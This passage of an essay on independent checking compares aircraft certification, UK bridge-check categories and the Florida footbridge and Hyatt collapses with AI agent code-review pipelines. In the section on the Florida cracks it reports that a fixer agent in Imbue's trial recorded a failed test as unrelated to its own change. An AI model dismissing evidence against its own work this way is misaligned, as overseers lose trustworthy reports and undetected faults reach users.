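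Among those who had a chance to question the design were Boeing's own engineers, Boeing employees with authority to approve work for the FAA, and the FAA's specialists. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel of regulators and NASA representatives, examined their work. Reuters quotes its finding that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". A reviewer could therefore find one part acceptable without seeing what the whole system could do.

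The FAA was formally independent of Boeing but knew too little about the new design. According to the Insurance Journal (2019), the panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the design and that those specialists had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) adds that Boeing had not briefed the regulators adequately. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA were closer to the design, but their employer wanted it approved. The panel found signs of "undue pressures" on them, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). An effective reviewer would have needed both the FAA's independence and access to Boeing's information.

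The response to the first crash again relied on pilots. On 7 November 2018, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that told crews which procedure to follow if the tail moved without their command. This gave crews information they had lacked, but they still had to recognise the problem and respond in time, and the second aircraft crashed four months later.

### What the safety record can show

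Airline accidents are rare, but this doesn't show how much independent review contributes to safety. Testing, operating experience and accident investigation also help prevent accidents, and pilots often deal with faults before they cause harm. There is also no good comparison group, because regulators would not let an airline carry passengers on aircraft whose critical software had not been independently checked.

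The number of faults that reviewers find can exaggerate their contribution. Suppose reviewers find 80 of 100 faults in a program and tests find 15 of the other 20, leaving five. If the tests would also have found 60 of the reviewers' 80, then 25 faults would have remained without the review, so the review kept only 20 from reaching the aircraft. To estimate that number, a manufacturer would have to run the same tests on the program as it was before the review.

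Ariane provides some direct evidence that review is useful. Lions says that reviews in a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of problems and potential failures. Without them, the rocket would surely have had many more faults, although tests might have found some of them. The same reviews missed the fault that destroyed the rocket, and Lions calls the review process a contributory factor in the failure.

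The safety record also reflects improvements made after failures. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators grounded the aircraft, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and limited its repeated commands. Future MAX flights will be safer partly because of what investigators learned from the crashes, so statistics on those flights will reflect both those lessons and the original reviews.

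The three failures are famous because the checks failed, so they can't show how often independent checks fail. They are better evidence of how several layers of checking can miss the same fault. Ariane's testers worked from a specification that left out the new rocket's flight path, NATS's backup ran the same program on the same flight plan, and the FAA assessed MCAS from documents that never described it as a whole.

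## Independent checking in civil engineering

A bridge has no backup if it fails, and its builders can't test its strength by loading it until it breaks. Much of its safety therefore depends on finding the designer's mistakes before construction. In the UK, a second engineer must check the design of nearly every structure on a main road. More complex structures require a checker who is more independent of the designer.

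### The box-girder collapses and the Merrison rules

The UK system grew out of the collapse of four steel bridges during construction between 1969 and 1971. The bridges were over the Danube in Austria, at Milford Haven in Wales, over the Yarra in Australia and at Koblenz in Germany. All four used box girders, which are long hollow beams made of thin steel plate. Box girders are light for their strength, but their plates can buckle, and some plates may carry larger forces during construction than in the finished bridge.

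The Yarra collapse killed 35 people in October 1970. Two halves of a span did not line up, so the builders placed concrete blocks on the higher half to push it down, and a plate buckled. The span fell after they undid bolts to flatten the buckle.

The UK government asked a committee led by the physicist Alec Merrison to investigate. The committee produced new rules for designing and building box girders, known as the Merrison rules. They were needed because the existing rules gave poor guidance on thin plates. A second engineer who followed the old rules could have approved the same unsafe design.

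After Merrison's report, the government also changed who checked what, as National Highways, which runs England's motorways and major roads, explains in *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025). The government continued to examine designers' criteria and methods but not their calculations, for which it required a certificate that somebody independent had checked them. For all but minor structures, it also required an "approval in principle", which is an agreement on the type of bridge, the materials and the methods of analysis before detailed design begins. Nearly all road-related structures have needed independent approval since then, according to Designing Buildings' *Design and Check Certificates*.

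### Four categories of check

National Highways has since replaced the February 2025 edition of its rules, which sorts structures into four categories:

| Category | Typical structure | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A single span of less than 5 metres that follows the standards in every respect | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 1 | A simple single span of 5 to 20 metres that follows the standards in every respect | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
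| 2 | Anything that does not fit the other categories | A separate team, which may belong to the same organisation |
| 3 | A complex structure, such as a novel design or a span of more than 50 metres | A team from a separate organisation |

The technical approval authority, which acts for the road's owner, can move a structure to a higher or lower category. For category 3, the designer proposes a checker, and the authority decides whether that checker has enough relevant experience.

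Similar categories apply to temporary works, such as the props and scaffolding that hold up a structure during construction. Temporary works normally fall into category 2 or 3 if their failure could affect a public road, even when the permanent structure is simple. The British Standard, BSI's *Code of practice for temporary works procedures* (2019), covers construction more generally, and a two-part edition replaced it in 2024. HSE, the UK's safety regulator, also expects contractors to inspect materials and components before putting them up, according to its *The management of temporary works in the construction industry*.

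People can choose the wrong category. TWfNZ's *Temporary Works Risk Assessment and Categorisation*, New Zealand guidance that uses the same four numbers, reports that users choose categories inconsistently. The earlier guide had little on how to judge the consequences of a failure. As with the levels for aircraft software, a team that underestimates the possible harm will get too weak a check.

### What the checker works from

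In the highest category, National Highways requires the checker to create a separate mathematical model of the structure and analyse it without exchanging calculation sheets with the designer. The two may use different methods and may talk to each other to make sure their results are comparable. The checker also has to confirm that the calculations match the drawings and specifications, because somebody could copy the wrong number onto a drawing even if the calculation is correct.

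National Highways requires separate analysis in every category, so the categories differ mainly in who does it. For temporary works, however, the *Temporary works design and checks certificate* from CITB, the construction industry's training board, requires independent calculations only for categories 2 and 3.

Suppose a beam 20 metres long has to carry 50 kilonewtons on every metre. The largest bending moment, which measures how strongly the load tries to bend the beam, is the load per metre times the length squared, divided by eight:

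50 × 20² / 8 = 2,500 kilonewton-metres

If the designer types a load of 40 instead of 50, the result is 2,000. An engineer who reads the calculation sheet will find the right formula and correct arithmetic, and could easily overlook the wrong load. One who starts from the requirements will get 2,500, which won't match the designer's result.

If the requirements contain the wrong load, both engineers will get 2,000. The approval in principle partly protects against this. The designer, the checker and the authority must all agree to it, so each can question the loads and methods before anyone does the detailed calculations. Any error left in the document after that can mislead the designer and the checker in the same way. The authority does not review the calculations, but it settles any disagreement the designer and the checker can't resolve.

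### European and German rules

The 2002 edition of EN 1990, the main European standard for structural design, set three levels of supervision. At the lowest level, designers checked their own work. At the normal level, someone else in the organisation checked it, and at the highest level a different organisation did. These levels were less strict than the UK categories, which always require a second engineer. They also mainly defined who did the check, while the UK rules define both who does it and how.

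Germany relies more on individual experts. For many larger or riskier buildings, an experienced engineer personally recognised by the state, called a *Prüfingenieur*, checks the design and inspects the construction. This engineer usually has the designer's calculations and makes separate ones for comparison where that seems useful. The check is less strictly separate from the designer's work than a UK category 3 check, but fees generally follow an official scale, so checkers have less reason to compete on price.

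### How many errors checkers find

Researchers can't safely leave new bridges unchecked for comparison, so they have planted errors and measured how well checkers find them. *Human error in structural reliability IV efficiency in design checking* reports a survey in which practising engineers checked calculations for the wind loads on a low building. It examined how detection of an error related to the error's size, its effect on the design and the time the engineers had spent. It concluded that the existing mathematical models of checking were too simple.

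Stewart and Melchers (1989), in *Checking Models in Structural Design*, proposed models for self-checking, detailed checking by another engineer, and a broader check of the whole design. The models include the size of the error, the time available and the checker's experience. The data on self-checking came from undergraduates' examination answers, and the rest came from surveys of practising engineers. They called the results preliminary, which seems right given such limited data.

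Whether a checker catches an error probably depends on the error's size. An experienced engineer will probably notice a load that is ten times too large, because the beam designed for it will look absurd. A 5% error looks normal but rarely does much harm. The most dangerous errors are likely those in between, which are too small to look strange but too large for the structure's safety margin.

The same researchers also studied how engineers make errors. *Human Error in Structural Design Tasks* (Melchers, 1989) modeled a larger task by combining the error rates for small ones, such as doing a calculation, looking up a value in a table or estimating a value between two entries. The model's predictions agreed reasonably well with surveys. *Structural Design and Design Checking* (Stewart and Melchers, 1989) used such results to identify parts of the design codes that engineers were likely to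 misinterpret. A designer and a checker could therefore make the same error by misreading the same clause, even if they work for separate companies.

The most optimistic result comes from *Error control in member design*, which simulated the design of a sloping roof beam in a steel building. Checks with an efficiency between 0.6 and 0.9 improved safety the most, and two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures from human error. If efficiency is the share of errors that a check finds, two independent checks would still miss between 1% (0.1²) and 16% (0.4²) of errors. Failures could still nearly disappear because a structure's safety margin makes many of the remaining errors harmless. But this was a simulation, and real checkers may tend to miss the same errors.

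How engineers explore a design may matter as much as what they know when it comes to noticing mistakes. Savoie and Frey, in *Detecting mistakes in engineering models*, gave engineers a computer model with a planted mistake and asked them to use it to improve a design. About half of those who changed one feature at a time noticed the mistake, but hardly any of those who changed several at once did. An engineer who changes only one feature can predict the result and will be surprised if the model gives a different one. However, the engineers didn't know the model contained a mistake, so the experiment resembles ordinary design work more than a formal check.

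### The Florida footbridge

On 15 March 2018, a new footbridge at Florida International University fell onto a road during construction. The collapse killed one worker and five people in vehicles. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), shows how a separate organisation can redo the calculations and still miss a fatal error.

The span was 174 feet (53 metres) long and had an unusual design, with a single row of concrete supports between the deck and a roof. Under the UK rules, it would have been in category 3. It failed at the joint where two of the supports met the deck near the northern end. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, had underestimated the force on the joint by nearly half and had overestimated the joint's strength.

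Florida's transport department required an independent review that used different programs and processes from the designer's. The designer, FIGG, first planned to have another of its own offices do the review, which would have been similar to a category 2 check in the UK. The department insisted on a separate firm, so FIGG asked for bids.

A firm called Louis Berger offered to do the work for $110,000, including an analysis of the joints. Two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger warned that a lower fee might mean less effort, but a day later it agreed to do the work for $61,000 in seven weeks instead of ten, with the scope officially unchanged.

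Louis Berger built its own computer model of the bridge, as the rules required. But the model represented only the finished bridge, and the analysis covered the forces in the supports but not in the joints between them. The firm's engineer told investigators he had suggested analysing the joints, but that FIGG had not agreed to the time and money. He also said the stages of construction were outside his scope. The NTSB disagreed, because the standards governing the review required it to cover those stages. The state's manual did not specifically mention the joints, but it asked for a comprehensive check.

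The firm then certified that it had independently verified the plans. Readers could not tell from the certificate that the review had left out the joints. A record of which parts the firm had analysed, and for which stages of construction, would have been more useful than a signature.

The firm also lacked the required qualification. The transport department had turned down its application in 2013 because its engineers had too little experience of complex concrete bridges. But the department's website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified, and the firm pointed to the website when FIGG asked.

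### The cracks

Cracks in the bridge were a warning that did not depend on anyone's calculations. On 24 February, workers removing the temporary supports heard a loud crack and found cracks at the joint that later failed. The cracks grew over the next 19 days, some to more than 40 times the width that engineers generally accept in reinforced concrete.

The inspection firm and the builder reported the cracks to FIGG, and the builder wrote that some were large and worrying. On 13 March, FIGG told the builder twice that the cracks were not a safety issue, and the builder passed this assurance on to a subcontractor. Two days later, FIGG's chief engineer for the project repeated it at a meeting with the builder, the inspection firm, the university and the transport department. According to the inspection firm's minutes, he also said that the cracks looked more significant in person than in photographs,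 but this remark does not appear in FIGG's minutes.

The cracks had grown after workers loosened steel rods inside one of the supports, so FIGG decided to tighten the rods again. This squeezed the joint together, but it also pushed the joint outwards with about 1.6 times as much force. The bridge collapsed immediately after the workers finished, while traffic was still running underneath. No independent engineer had checked the repair plan.

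The NTSB concluded that FIGG's calculation errors were the probable cause of the collapse, and that Louis Berger's inadequate review contributed to it. It also blamed FIGG for failing to recognise what the cracks meant and for not getting an independent review of the repair.

At least four organisations besides FIGG knew about the cracks, but they relied on FIGG's opinion, so in effect only FIGG judged the danger. A fixer in Imbue's trial made a similar mistake when it recorded a failed test as unrelated to its change. In both cases, whoever did the work also decided whether the evidence against it counted. A team of engineers or agents needs somebody else to make that decision, and somebody with the authority to stop the work. ASCE's *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, a commentary by a committee of US civil engineers, likewise stresses the importance of defining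 roles and responsibilities.

### A change that nobody calculated

Two walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed on 17 July 1981, killing 114 people. In the original design, steel rods hung from the ceiling, passed through the beams of the fourth-floor walkway and continued down to the second-floor walkway. Nuts on the rods held up each walkway separately, so the fourth-floor beams did not carry the weight of the second-floor walkway.

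The company that made the steelwork proposed using two sets of shorter rods. One set would hold the fourth-floor walkway, and the other would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor beams. This is like two people hanging from a rope, with the lower person holding the upper person's legs instead of the rope. The rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's grip has to support both people. Similarly, the change left the weight on the upper rods the same but doubled the load on their connections to the fourth-floor beams.

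The structural engineering firm approved drawings that showed the change, but nobody calculated whether the new connections were strong enough. Investigators from the US National Bureau of Standards found that even the original connections would have had only about 60% of the strength the building code required. The new connections, which carried twice the load, had about 30%.

To prevent this, National Highways requires a new agreement and revised certificates for any change with structural implications, even during construction. Agent pipelines need a similar rule because a fixer often changes code that a reviewer has already examined. If the team reviews only the fixer's response to each comment, it could miss a small change that affects another part of the program.

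### Protection that needs no second opinion

In addition to having designs checked, engineers make structures stronger than they calculate is necessary. They assume larger loads than they expect and weaker materials than they order. A structure's safety factor is the ratio of its strength to the load it is meant to carry.

Suppose a hanger has to carry 100 kilonewtons and the code requires a safety factor of 1.7. If the designer estimates the load at 80 kilonewtons, the hanger will be built to hold 80 × 1.7 = 136, which is still enough. If the designer estimates it at 50, the hanger will hold only 85 and will fail. The safety factor makes moderate errors harmless without anyone having to find them, but an error of a factor of two can exceed the margin. Both the Florida bridge and the Hyatt walkways had errors of about that size, as well as connections that were already too weak.

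Redundancy can give further protection, because if one part of a structure breaks, other parts may be able to carry its load. FIGG wrongly believed that the Florida bridge had this redundancy, and the whole span fell when one joint failed.

A load test provides direct evidence of strength. Before a bridge opens, engineers may park heavy lorries on it and measure how far it bends. The result doesn't depend on the designer's model, although engineers need some prediction to judge whether the bending is normal. The test covers only the loads and conditions on that day. The Florida bridge cracked when it first had to carry its own weight, which was in effect an unplanned load test.

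Site inspectors mostly check whether the builders followed the drawings, so they protect against errors in construction rather than in design. In Florida, investigators found that the steel in the failed joint closely matched FIGG's plans and that concrete samples met the required strength. The plans themselves were wrong, so comparing the joint with them would have revealed little.

Software often has no equivalent of a safety factor. Making a beam 10% thicker usually makes it stronger, and a small error in its thickness usually has a small effect. But in a program, one wrong symbol can make every answer wrong. For example, the program that alternated between l − k and l − k + 1 had no version that erred slightly on the safe side. Ariane 5's engineers did keep a margin by limiting their processor's workload to 80%, but this protected against running out of time, not against a faulty assumption.

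Software teams can still limit the harm an error causes, although this does not make the software correct. For example, a bank's program could block any transfer above a fixed sum until a person approves it, whatever the rest of the code calculates. A company can also release a new version to 1% of its users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

### Four comparisons with agent pipelines

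| | Complex highway structures in the UK | Most critical aircraft software | Agent pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| How teams secure independence | The checker belongs to a separate organisation | Someone other than the author verifies specified items | A new session, and sometimes a different model |
| What the checker works from | Agreed requirements and separate calculations | Written requirements, linked to code and tests | Usually the request and the writer's code |
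| What evidence comes from outside | Load tests, site inspection and visible damage | Tests, simulators, flights and accident investigations | Tests, other automatic checks and reports from users |
| Who answers for a failed check | The engineers and companies that sign the certificates | The manufacturer, which has to satisfy a regulator | Usually the company that releases the software |

Using a checker from a separate organisation mainly protects the checker from pressure by the designer's employer. The checker may still make the same mistakes as the designer, because engineers everywhere learn similar methods and use the same design codes. Agents don't depend on a client for their next job, so this kind of separation matters less for them. Shared mistakes are a greater problem for agents, because two sessions of the same model are much more alike than two engineers are.

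But a team can control what an agent knows far more reliably than what an engineer knows. The UK ban on exchanging calculation sheets relies largely on the engineers' honesty, whereas a pipeline can keep the writer's code out of the second agent's session. A team that cuts an agent's time or budget may still repeat the problem with Louis Berger's reduced fee and get a review that omits the difficult parts. In that case, the approval should state what the agent left out.

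An engineer who recalculates a design is most like an agent that writes a second program or a set of tests from the request alone, rather than one that reads the finished program. An agent can now do this quickly, whereas a second analysis of a bridge can take weeks. The check is less powerful for software, because bridge designers share detailed design codes that specify loads and required strengths. Most new programs have no such standard, so both agents may have to guess what the user wanted. The comparison also covers less, because two programs can be compared only on the inputs that somebody tries, whereas two engineers can compare their results at every important point in a structure.

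A software team can collect far more evidence before release than bridge engineers can. Engineers can't overload a real bridge a million times, but the Bun team could run its program on 100 billion generated inputs. If a test breaks the program, the team loses almost nothing and can run it again. A company can also correct a fault in a few hours and send the new version to every user, while strengthening a finished bridge may take months. It can therefore be reasonable to release software with much less checking than a bridge would need, provided the software's errors are visible and easy to reverse.

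Software is easy to revise, which is also a risk because it encourages constant change. A bridge's design may stay the same for decades after it opens, so a good check remains useful. A program may change many times a day, and any of those changes could introduce a serious fault, as the change to the Hyatt walkways did. Revision also can't undo some kinds of harm, such as leaking one firm's data to another. And faulty software rarely gives a warning like the Florida cracks. Gravity loads every joint of a bridge all the time, but a fault in a program may stay hidden until a particular input triggers it, possibly from an attacker who has searched for it.

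Engineers can lose their careers over a failed check. In the UK, the team leader and a senior representative of the organisation both sign the certificate, and the authority's approval doesn't relieve the designer or the checker of responsibility. After the Hyatt collapse, Missouri revoked the licences of two of the engineers. No model can hold a licence or pay compensation, so a person or company has to answer for an agent's review. Louis Berger's engineer signed and sealed his certificates, but that didn't make his check adequate. Making somebody sign for code they haven't read or tested would likewise assign the blame without making the code any safer.

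A software company can, however, measure its agents far more thoroughly than anyone has measured engineers. Stewart and Melchers had to rely on surveys and students' examination answers. The company could plant thousands of known errors in copies of its code every week, have its agents review the copies, and count the errors they miss. This would cost little and put nobody at risk, and the company could repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the instructions. The test would still cover only the kinds of error that somebody had thought to plant.
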